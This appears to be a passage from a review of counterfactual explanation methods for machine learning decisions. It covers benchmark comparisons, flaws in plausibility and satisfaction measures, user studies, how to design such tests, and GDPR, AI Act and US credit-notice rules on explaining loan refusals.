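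Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, ran DiCE, growing spheres, a prototype method and Wachter and colleagues' method on decision trees, random forests and neural networks to see whether the type of model matters. They used five datasets at first and 25 in the version later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*. The type of model made no significant difference in their tests. The CARLA results don't fit this finding well. On the census data, Wachter and colleagues' method succeeded for everyone with the logistic regression, taking 0.03 seconds on average, but for only half with the neural network, taking 15.72 seconds.

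The two benchmarks also give different results for growing spheres, which had the best sparsity in Moreira and colleagues' tests but made nearly four unnecessary changes per person in CARLA. This is probably because they tested different versions of the algorithm. The CARLA version, as Pawelczyk and colleagues describe it, stops at the first point it finds across the boundary, while the original method goes on to undo unnecessary changes.

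Moreira and colleagues conclude that evaluators should inspect the counterfactuals themselves as well as measure them. For a decision tree, they compare the paths that x and x′ take. The tests at which the paths diverge show what the explainer exploited, and a person who knows the subject can judge whether that makes sense.

### The 2026 benchmark

CEL, the benchmark Furman and colleagues published in July 2026, controls more of these conditions. It covers 14 methods and 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for predicting a number. The researchers divided each dataset into five parts, trained the models on four and explained records from the fifth, then repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They applied every explainer to the same models, a linear one and a neural network for each type of task.

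Their main comparison covers seven explainers for individual decisions on seven of the datasets. Three of the explainers are new to this report: CADEX, which adapts a method for making adversarial examples; SACE, a case-based method credited to Keane and Smyth; and a method by Artelt and Hammer that restricts the search to regions of high density.

| Property | Did best | Did less well |
|---|---|---|
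| Validity | most explainers, with C-CHVAE and PPCEF the most consistent | CADEX on mixed data; Artelt and Hammer's method varied most |
| Distance | CADEX, then PPCEF and C-CHVAE | SACE |
| Few features changed | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX | |
| Density under a normalizing flow | PPCEF and C-CHVAE | DiCE and CADEX |
| Average running time | C-CHVAE (11.7 seconds) | CEGP (474.4 seconds) |

Wachter and colleagues' method, which is not among these seven, took under a second. A running time of eight minutes may be acceptable for a developer studying one strange decision, but not for a bank answering thousands of applicants.

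DiCE's low density also conflicts with the benchmark by Moreira and colleagues, who rated DiCE best overall because they considered its counterfactuals plausible. They compared it with only three other algorithms, none of which searches a generative model.

Among methods that summarise recourse for a whole population, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE found valid counterfactuals for nearly everyone, while AReS often failed, with a validity of only 0.17 on the census data. Furman and colleagues attribute this to its search for a single fixed change that suits everyone. But Rawal and Lakkaraju designed AReS to return a set of rules for different subgroups, so the low figure may partly reflect how the benchmark ran it. When AReS did succeed, its counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs than those of the other two, perhaps because it succeeded mainly on easy cases.

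Two of the benchmark's conclusions are each based on a comparison of only two methods. For subgroups, GLANCE's counterfactuals were valid more often than those of T-CREx, which were closer and more plausible but had very low success rates. For models that predict a number, Wachter and colleagues' method was about nine times faster than CEARM, a method based on Bayesian optimisation, and produced more plausible counterfactuals. Furman and colleagues call Wachter and colleagues' method the clear choice for regression, but a comparison with one other method is weak evidence for that.

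Neither regression method was very accurate. The task was to raise the prediction by 20 percent of its range, and both missed the target by about 10 percent of the range on average, or half the requested increase.

The benchmark also leaves out tree ensembles, and it does not score robustness or fairness, which the researchers leave to future work.

### How the measure affects the ranking

The distance from x′ to the nearest record is meant to measure plausibility, but it also tends to be smaller when x′ is close to x. The random forest from earlier approves our applicant after a $3,000 debt repayment only because several thresholds happen to overlap. This counterfactual is 3/4 = 0.75 MADs from the applicant, so if the applicant's own record is in the reference data, the distance to the nearest record is at most 0.75. Waiting 2.6 years gives a counterfactual 0.9 MADs from its nearest record,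 that of an approved applicant with four years in the job. The repayment therefore gets the better plausibility score, although no approved record supports it.

Counting only approved records fixes this example. The repayment is then 0.2 + 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.95 MADs from the nearest approved record, and waiting is still 0.9 away. CEM, CEGP and Wachter and colleagues' method had the best plausibility scores in the 2022 survey. The bias probably helped them, because each returns one counterfactual that stays near x.

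CARLA's measure, the share of nearby records with the wanted decision, has the opposite tendency. It gives lower scores to counterfactuals just across the boundary, because they still have many refused applicants around them. Growing spheres and the method of Wachter and colleagues, which both stop soon after crossing, scored only 30 and 23 percent in the table above. The same output can therefore look plausible under one measure and implausible under the other.

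Another problem is that CEL measures density with the same type of normalizing flow that PPCEF uses. Some of the researchers behind CEL also developed PPCEF, and they justify the choice by the results in the PPCEF paper. Any flow will overestimate the density of some regions, and a search for high density like PPCEF's tends to end up in them. A second flow of the same type, trained on similar data, is likely to make the same overestimates and give PPCEF's counterfactuals high scores.

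PPCEF's result may still be real. C-CHVAE, which uses an autoencoder instead of a flow, also had high density. But Furman and colleagues conclude that SACE is best for "manifold adherence", which they associate with the local outlier factor. On HELOC, PPCEF's outlier factor was also far worse than that of counterfactuals built from past cases. A benchmark that includes an explainer that optimises density should judge plausibility by at least one measure that none of its explainers optimises.

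Stability scores can mislead too. In the 2022 survey, Wachter and colleagues' method looked very stable, largely because the software started each search from x instead of from random values. The method also often found no counterfactual for one of the two similar inputs that the measure compares.

### When the measures disagree

In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Jerzy Stefanowski argues more broadly from such conflicts that, beyond checking validity, there are no clear guidelines for relying on any single measure of a counterfactual. Explainers optimise particular criteria, and the papers introducing them generally report better results on selected measures. Stefanowski compares the flow of new explanation methods to what the statistician David Hand called an "illusion of progress" in classification.

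I think the argument is right about overall rankings, but some comparisons are less ambiguous. Whether an explainer returned anything, and whether it changed a feature that had to stay fixed, are matters of fact. Once someone has chosen a distance and constraints, so is the size of the smallest change. For random forests, exact methods can compute it, which makes it possible to measure how far a heuristic overshoots. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) sets up such a test with 1,000 inputs per forest on five datasets, comparing two exact methods, its own and OCEAN, with heuristics that include Feature Tweaking and DiCE. (DiCE here is a version that samples inputs at random, whereas CARLA used the one based on gradients.)

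Where the criteria conflict, Stefanowski recommends using the Pareto front. On all five measures in the CARLA table, DiCE does better than Wachter and colleagues' method and at least as well as CEM, so neither of those is on the front. Growing spheres is on it because it is the fastest and changes the fewest fixed features, and DiCE is on it because its counterfactuals have the most nearby records with the wanted decision.

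AR-LIME also stays on the front because it made the fewest unnecessary changes, even though it fails 72 percent of the time. This is a weakness of Pareto comparisons, since an explainer that is best on one criterion stays on the front whatever its other faults. Adding criteria makes this problem worse. CEM had the smallest average changes in CARLA, so including distance would put it back on the front and leave only Wachter and colleagues' method off. It makes sense to set a minimum success rate before comparing anything else.

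Stępka and colleagues apply the idea to individual counterfactuals instead of average scores. They pool the output of several explainers, discard anything invalid or impossible to act on, and then remove dominated candidates, which shrinks the set by about 80 percent on average. They use the ideal-point rule to pick one from the rest, partly because people choose less well from a long list. Working person by person helps because an explainer with poor average scores may still find the best option for a particular applicant. However, every explainer has to run for every request, which could take many minutes if CEGP is one of them.

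### Choosing an explainer

No explainer is best overall, so the choice depends on what the user has and needs. Limited access to the model rules out the most options, because usually only the model's owner, such as a bank, can use gradients or exact solvers.

The benchmarks above almost entirely use tabular data, and explainers for graphs are studied separately. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2024) discuss 14 graph methods and 22 datasets in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, and test most of the methods in a shared library called GRETEL.

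Some users need a guarantee that covers more than one altered input. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, compute explanations that give new values for some features, list others that must stay the same, and guarantee a different decision whatever values the remaining features take. For our applicant, one such explanation is an income of $70,000 with debt unchanged. The bank would then approve the loan regardless of time in the job, so the advice still holds if the applicant has to change employers to get the raise. The sceptical reason described earlier, which also let debt vary, required an income of $133,400.

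Ignatiev and colleagues use solvers to find these explanations for boosted trees and neural networks. The explanations generally change no more features than those from popular explainers that return a single point. But like other exact methods, this one needs the complete model.

More than one row of the table below may apply. For example, a bank with a tree ensemble and thousands of requests could use a counterfactual map to find the smallest change quickly.

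| What matters | Situation | Explainers to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Can only run the model, no past records | Growing spheres or genetic search | Results vary between runs and may be unrealistic |
| Model access | Can run the model and has past records | Copying values from records, as NICE does | Weak for unusual applicants; may expose other people's data |
| Model access | Has the model's gradient | Minimising a loss; DiCE for several options | No proof that the change is the smallest |
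| Data type | Images or text | Diffusion models for images, language models for text | The result partly reflects the generator |
| Data type | Graphs | Explainers designed for graphs | The altered graph must obey the rules of its domain |
| Guarantee | Smallest change, or proof that none exists | Integer or constraint programming | Needs the whole model; slow for large ones |
| Guarantee | Decision holds whatever some features do | Ignatiev and colleagues' method | Needs the whole model; may require a larger change |
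| Guarantee | Likely to survive retraining | RobX or BetaRCE | Larger changes for everyone |
| Guarantee | Accounts for side effects of an action | Causal recourse | Needs to know which features affect which |
| Time | Many requests about one model | A trained generator, or a counterfactual map for tree ensembles | Has to be rebuilt when the model changes |
| Time | One summary for thousands of people | GLOBE-CE or GLANCE | Advice fits individuals less closely |

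## Testing counterfactuals on people

A formula can measure how close or realistic a counterfactual is, but not whether an applicant understands it or would act on it. Of the 117 papers that Keane and colleagues reviewed in 2021, 36 (31 percent) reported a study with people, and 25 (21 percent) tested a specific method on people. Only 7 of the 100 methods discussed earlier came with a study comparing methods on users. Some later papers quote the 21 percent as the share with any user testing, which makes such testing look slightly rarer than it was. But many of the 36 studies had few participants or poor statistics, and many compared counterfactuals only with no explanation, so they can't show which kind of counterfactual is best.

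The studies also measure different outcomes. An explanation may help people predict a model's decisions or get better at a task. It may also satisfy them, make them trust the model, or persuade them to act. Success on one outcome doesn't guarantee success on the others.

### Predicting what the model will do

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 volunteers use an app that decides whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. It uses five features: units of alcohol, drinking time, weight, sex and whether the person's stomach is full. In the training phase, participants guessed the app's decision for each person, then saw the right answer with one of three texts. The counterfactual text might say that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. The causal text said that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units,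 and the control text said only that he was over the limit. In the test phase, participants judged new cases without explanations or feedback.

People who had seen counterfactuals predicted the app's decisions more accurately than the control group, but no more accurately than people who had seen causal explanations. They were still more satisfied with the explanations than the causal group, and trusted them more. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a simulated blood-sugar app. Contrastive rules made people feel that they understood the app better, which would have looked like success in a satisfaction survey. But these people predicted the app's behaviour no better than a control group and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

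In the drink-driving study, people found explanations easier to understand when the feature was a category than when it was a number. This may be because a category with two values has only one alternative, whereas "3 units instead of 5" leaves the outcome at 4 unclear. Most explainers treat the two kinds of feature alike.

Giving a range instead of a single value reduces this uncertainty. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared the two in an online experiment with 252 people, using loan applications that a random forest had rejected. Some participants saw a single counterfactual, and others saw a range for each feature, where any combination of values inside the ranges guaranteed approval.

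For our applicant, the single counterfactual might be 3.6 years in the job with nothing else changed. The ranges might be 3.6 to 10 years in the job, an income of $40,000 to $60,000 and a debt of at most $12,000. Someone who expects to return with four years in the job, an income of $45,000 and a debt of $10,000 can see from the ranges that the bank will approve the loan, but would have to guess if they had only the single counterfactual.

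Participants answered 12 questions about which change would lead to approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application was most likely to cause a refusal if changed slightly.

| Average score | Single counterfactual | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confidence in predictions (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

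The format of the explanation (numbers, a sentence or a chart) made no clear difference to understanding, although people with charts finished in 6 minutes on average, compared with just over 8 for those with sentences. Many people who saw single counterfactuals assumed that an application close to the counterfactual would probably succeed, which is risky near a decision boundary.

VanNostrand and colleagues kept the explanations on the screen during the questions, so they measured how well people could use an explanation. Warren and colleagues measured what people had learned. Ranges also contain more information, and some of the questions were about that information. The advantage of ranges still matters in practice, because few applicants will return with exactly the recommended values.

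### Learning from close or plausible counterfactuals

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether people learn more from plausible counterfactuals than from close ones. Their 100 participants played an online game called Alien Zoo, in which players feed a pack of aliens a mix of five plants without knowing which are nutritious. The pack grows or shrinks depending on the mix. One plant makes the pack grow, but only when the amount of at least one of two other plants is right. After every two feedings, the game shows players what they could have chosen for a better result.

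One group received the closest counterfactuals, and the other received plausible ones, which in this study meant examples from the model's training data. Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible ones to teach more because they show what typical data looks like. In a survey after the game, the two groups rated the explanations similarly useful and understandable.

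Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual plausible when it resembles what happened, so the closest ones may have seemed more plausible to the players. A simpler reason may be that a training example often differs from the original case in more features than necessary. In our loan example, the nearest approved record has $2,000 more income, $2,000 less debt and three more years in the job. An applicant who sees only this record can't tell that the three extra years alone would have been enough.

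The result applies to learning but probably not to advice. Players knew nothing about alien diets, so no suggestion could seem absurd to them, whereas a loan applicant would notice an absurd suggestion immediately.

### Accepting advice and acting on it

Most recourse methods are based on the assumption that people prefer the smallest change. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted a profile with 16 features, such as education, position and working hours, and waited two weeks for a decision. All were refused. Each then received five suggested changes of different sizes and rated, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable each suggestion was as an explanation for the refusal and how willing they were to carry it out.

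The number and total size of the changes in a suggestion were unrelated to how reasonable people found it. People were most willing to act on the smallest changes, and their willingness fell as the changes grew, then levelled off. One participant responded to the suggestion of a university degree with "That's it?" and gave it a low rating as an explanation. Another, who would have had to rise from employee to company president, gave the top rating because the two careers were so different.

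The experiment's design makes the first result less surprising. The lender's hidden rule refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and everyone had asked for a third of their income. Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the profiles and built the suggestions by comparing each participant with people who earned enough to qualify. A suggested change could have reversed the decision only if it also raised the person's income. A participant who doubted that two more hours of teleworking a day could explain the refusal was therefore right. The result on willingness to act is more informative, though participants only said what they would do.

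People may also prefer counterfactuals with slightly more changes than the minimum. Keane and colleagues describe studies at the University of Ulm in which participants rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one.

Which kind of explanation people prefer also depends on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six scenes in which an automated home or office did something unexpected, such as locking a meeting room. Participants tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the system had done. They found the causal explanations better worded, but rated the content of both kinds about equally. These findings are tentative because the sample was small and recruited through personal contacts.

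### Do computed measures match people's ratings?

If the usual measures of proximity, sparsity and plausibility matched human judgement, researchers could rely on benchmarks and run fewer user studies. Liedeker and colleagues tested for this match in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026). They used CEGP, the prototype method, to explain a boosted-tree model on three datasets, and selected 85 counterfactuals: 30 about whether a mushroom is poisonous, 30 about obesity levels and 25 about heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings.

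Participants judged whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged these five ratings into one quality score and compared it with seven computed measures. Four were sparsity, proximity, the distance to the nearest training records and the diversity of the changed features. The other three were:

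- the *oracle score*, which is high when a second model agrees with the new prediction;
- the *trust score*, which is high when the counterfactual is closer to records of its new class than to other classes;
- *completeness*, the share of the model's most important features, weighted by importance, that the counterfactual changes.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score, at 0.31. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. Results differed so much between the three datasets that no measure worked for all of them.

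Combining the measures did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with five types of prediction model. On average, every type for which they report a figure did worse than predicting the mean rating for every counterfactual. Random forests did best. Their most detailed example is satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, where the best combination of three measures explained 33 percent of the variation in ratings and adding more measures made the predictions worse.

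#### How much the weak correlations prove

The sample size for this comparison is the number of counterfactuals, not the number of people. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.5, but would often miss a smaller one. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the same reliability takes about 85 counterfactuals, which is the total across all three datasets. The pooled result is therefore reasonable evidence that none of the measures is a close substitute for human ratings, but the results for single datasets are much less certain. Those results also include 126 correlations (seven measures, six ratings and three datasets), so about six should reach the 5 percent significance level by chance.

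The small sample also makes the failed predictions less conclusive. A regression with seven measures and about 20 training examples will usually fit noise, even if some of the measures are useful. The best of the 127 combinations of measures may also have performed well by chance.

Using only one explainer, CEGP, probably also weakened the correlations, because its counterfactuals may differ less from one another than those of several explainers would. The average quality scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, and individual raters agreed poorly. Both make the scores harder for any measure to predict. A comparison that included an unrealistic counterfactual from a simple gradient search might have shown a stronger relationship.

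The direction of the correlations is uncertain too. On the questionnaire, 1 meant "Definitely Yes" and 4 meant "Definitely No", so a low number was a good rating. The paper doesn't mention reversing the numbers before the analysis, but its interpretation makes sense only if high numbers were good.

| Dataset | Reported correlations with ratings | Meaning if high ratings are good | Meaning if low ratings are good |
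|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | −0.38 to −0.64 for several measures, including number and size of changes | People preferred fewer, smaller changes | People preferred more, larger changes |
| Obesity | 0.37 to 0.52 for diversity, trust score and completeness | People preferred more comprehensive explanations | People preferred less comprehensive explanations |
| Heart disease | None significant | No clear preference | No clear preference |

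The average ratings suggest that at least some of the reported numbers were not reversed. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, compared with 2.12 to 2.20 for the other questions. On the original scale, where lower is better, this means that people found the explanations easier to understand than to accept as plausible or satisfying, as one would expect. If the correlations use the same numbers, even the trust score correlates in the wrong direction, because higher scores went with worse ratings. The correlations are weak either way, but until the coding is clear, the study can't show whether people prefer fewer changes.

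### What goes with satisfaction

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, predicted satisfaction from people's other ratings instead of from computed measures. They analysed ratings from 196 of 206 participants, who each judged 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The seven qualities together explained about 72 percent of the variation in satisfaction, even for counterfactuals the prediction model had not seen.

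The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, or whether the changes seemed realistic to carry out, and trust that the changes would have the promised effect. One extra point for either on a six-point scale went with about 0.36 points more satisfaction, with the other ratings held fixed. Completeness came next, at 0.17. The qualities other than feasibility and trust still explained 58 percent of the variation in satisfaction when those two were left out. Complexity was largely separate from the other qualities, so a more detailed explanation was not necessarily less satisfying.

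These figures don't show that making advice more feasible would raise satisfaction by the same amount, because each person gave all the ratings and someone who likes an explanation may rate everything about it highly. Liedeker and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with a single underlying factor accounting for 74 percent of the variation in their five ratings. Domnich and colleagues also found that people with medical or machine-learning experience rated the explanations differently, so ratings from the general public may not predict what doctors or developers want.

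The results of Liedeker and colleagues' study suggest that its seven computed measures miss whether a change is feasible. Feasibility depends on the person, and none of the measures includes any information about the person's life.

### Personal costs and limits

One way to include that information is to weight each feature by how hard the particular person finds it to change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) began with a pilot study of 20 people, who each chose between two counterfactuals in 20 loan scenarios. One counterfactual had the smaller total change, and the other had the smaller total after the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. People chose the one with the smaller unweighted change in about 64 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by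 chance, so the researchers' weights predicted people's choices less well than using no weights. One participant, for example, would rather have changed jobs than borrowed less.

For the main study, Choudhury and colleagues interviewed people twice. In the first session, each participant made 25 choices between pairs of counterfactuals. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's weights, with the pairwise-comparison model that Rawal and Lakkaraju had tried only in simulations. In the second session, participants chose between the option favoured by their own weights and the one with the smaller unweighted change, and they picked the first 80 percent of the time.

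In the second session, the interviewer also looked for personal limits. If someone preferred a $500 raise to a smaller loan, the interviewer kept increasing the raise until they switched to the loan or refused both. Many people had a clear limit, and one said that a raise of more than 20 percent would require a new job. People chose options with rounded numbers about half the time, so rounding made no difference.

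In the resulting model, people choose in two stages. They first rule out any option that exceeds one of their limits, and then pick the one with the smallest weighted change. Suppose our applicant finds it twice as hard to change time in the job by one MAD as to change income by one MAD. Waiting 2.6 years is then a weighted change of 2 × 1.3 = 2.6, and earning $21,700 more is one of 2.17, so the applicant should prefer the raise. But if they can't increase their income by more than 20 percent, or $8,000, the first stage rules out the raise and leaves the wait.

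This model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, or 84 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 93 percent, even if the cases were independent. Both options were within the person's limits in all 32 cases, so these cases tested the model's weights but not its first stage. The researchers also developed the model from the same study, which they acknowledge may make it look better than it is. The paper reports 43 participants in some places and 41 in others because two people didn't complete both sessions. It also describes the pilot result as a share of choices in one passage and a share of participants in another.

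The study still makes a good case against using the same costs for everyone. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that nobody had seriously benchmarked such costs, computationally or with people. They propose four tests of whether a cost function behaves sensibly, and suggest using language models in place of human labellers. Because people differ so much, a language model's estimate is probably best used as a starting point that the applicant can correct.

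Asking applicants directly about their preferences takes time, but a few questions may be enough. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* reports finding changes that take less effort after only a handful of questions, though it didn't test the method on real users. Letting people explore the model themselves is another option. According to *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), users of one such tool, GAM Coach, liked being in control, but counterintuitive suggestions sometimes confused them.

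### How to design a test

Suppose the bank wants to know whether to give refused applicants a single counterfactual or a set of ranges.

The task given to participants should match the purpose of the explanation. If the aim is understanding, participants can study some explained decisions and then predict new ones with the explanations hidden, as in Warren and colleagues' experiment. If the aim is to help people contest decisions, a bank, for example, can put errors into some records and ask participants which errors changed the outcome. If the aim is to give advice, participants should respond to suggestions based on their own circumstances, and following those suggestions must change the model's decision. The test should also include some wrong predictions, to show whether an explanation makes people trust the model too much.

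Researchers should assign participants to groups at random. One control group should get the decision with no explanation, and another should get a simpler explanation than a counterfactual, such as the main cause of the refusal. Warren and colleagues needed the second control group to discover that causal explanations worked as well as counterfactuals for prediction. A pilot helps to set the task's difficulty. In the first experiment in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), players without explanations learned so little that the researchers ran a second experiment with a simpler version of the game.

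**Outcome measure.** The bank should choose one main outcome before collecting data, and measure performance separately from satisfaction and trust. For explanations that give advice, *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) provides a questionnaire about how actionable they are. Its ratings agreed with the choices of a separate group who compared explanations in pairs. The report should state the direction of every rating scale and whether any scores were reversed.

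**Sample size.** For two groups, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level takes about

n = 16 / d²

people per group, where d is the expected difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Detecting half a standard deviation takes 64 people per group, and a fifth takes 400. Testing several hypotheses requires more, because each needs a stricter threshold. VanNostrand and colleagues tested eight, so they lowered theirs from 0.05 to 0.00625. They calculated that they needed 247 participants and recruited 264, which left enough after they excluded 12, mostly for failing attention checks.

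None of the experiments described here followed people to see whether they carried out the advice. A bank could do this by randomly giving refused applicants different versions of the advice and counting how many later return and get the loan. To detect a rise in that share from 10 to 15 percent, it would need nearly 700 applicants in each group. With advice like "wait 2.6 years", the trial would have to run at least that long.

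## Issuing counterfactuals to people affected by a decision

After a bank finds and checks a counterfactual, it has to decide what to tell the applicant. Refused applicants are entitled to some explanation in both the European Union and the United States. The main rules in both places don't mention counterfactuals, so whether one is enough depends on how courts and regulators interpret more general duties.

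### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts a company's fully automated decisions when they significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of credit. Article 22 allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, people can ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71, in the non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the particular decision.

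In 2017, Wachter and colleagues read these provisions narrowly. Companies have to inform people before processing their data, when no decision has been made, so they can only describe the system in general terms. A lender might explain how a low credit rating can affect payment options. People can invoke Article 15(1)(h) after a decision, but European data protection authorities suggested in their guidelines that it covered the same general information. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals could "meet and exceed" the law's requirements, because they give applicants some insight into their own case without revealing how the model works internally.

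In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union read the law more broadly. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what information CK was entitled to.

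The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result in their case, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The judgment also deals with counterfactuals, without using the term. For profiling like CK's, the Court wrote, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This allows a counterfactual explanation but does not require one, and the Court gave it only as an example. The judgment does not require the change to be the smallest possible or one that the person can make. That makes sense, because the Court sees the right's main purpose as helping people contest decisions, and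 a feature that nobody can change may matter most for that.

A counterfactual alone may fall short, because the Court also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. If our applicant learns only that 3.6 years in the job would have been enough, they don't know that the bank also used their income and debt, so the bank should list all three features.

Trade secrets can limit the explanation, but the company has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests in each case and decides. Wachter and colleagues were therefore right that companies need not publish their algorithms. But since the ruling, a counterfactual is better seen as one way to meet the law than to exceed it.

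### The AI Act

Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. People significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Credit assessment of individuals counts as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

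When a person makes the final decision using a model's score, a counterfactual for the model explains only part of that decision. Suppose a loan officer sees our applicant's score and then decides. Waiting 2.6 years would raise the score enough, but the officer might still refuse the loan for a reason that isn't in the model.

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, didn't change that date. The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, don't alter Article 86 either. But for Annex III uses, they postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the main duties for those systems, to 2 December 2027, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows.

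A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed many provisions but not this one. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators from the Act if their high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A private bank that installed its model in 2026 and kept the design might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86.

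### Credit notices in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse-action notice* that gives specific reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rule, stated in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using machine learning have the same duty. It added that the reasons help people improve their credit standing or correct a lender's mistake.

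These reasons differ from a counterfactual. Under Regulation B's official commentary, a lender can choose them by comparing the applicant's points for each feature with the average among applicants who narrowly passed. Suppose those applicants on average earn $55,000, have been in their job for three years and owe $18,000.

| Feature | Our applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Difference |
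|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Income | 2.4 | 3.3 | −0.9 |
| Debt | −1.2 | −1.8 | +0.6 |

The notice would give time in the job and income as the reasons. It does not have to state how much more of either the applicant needs, or that more time alone would be enough. The counterfactual "3.6 years in the job" supplies both facts but omits income, which lowered the applicant's score by nearly as much. An explainer restricted to changes that people can make would leave out an old bankruptcy, even if it was the main reason for the refusal. A US lender should therefore add a counterfactual to the reasons rather than replace them with it.

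The duty to give reasons still applied in December 2026, although the guidance on it has changed. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 CFPB guidance documents, including *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, but didn't change the statute or Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the agency restated the duty in a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026, though this may be a mistaken reference to the 2022 circular. The CFPB also revised Regulation B in 2026, but the summary of its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists changes on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, not on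 adverse action notices.

### Using a counterfactual to contest a decision

None of the user studies described earlier tested whether counterfactuals help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote (2026) address this question by argument in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They conclude that counterfactuals expose some errors but are a poor way to find others.

They define *contestability* as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, which for them includes having it reviewed or rerun. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not prove that there was one. A person seeking recourse accepts the decision as sound and cooperates with the bank, whereas a person contesting it suspects a fault that the bank may prefer they don't find.

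Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skilled service work after a personality test. Behm's complaint depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had done better on the test, because otherwise the test isn't why he was turned down. He also has to show that his condition explains his results and doesn't affect his work. In a different case, "You would have been offered an interview if you were white" could be enough by itself to show discrimination.

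The useful counterfactual may not be the nearest one. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. An explainer that looks for the smallest change might report only the extra year. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race too, since any measure of "smallest" is open to dispute. Explainers built for recourse are especially likely to miss it, because they exclude features that people can't change.

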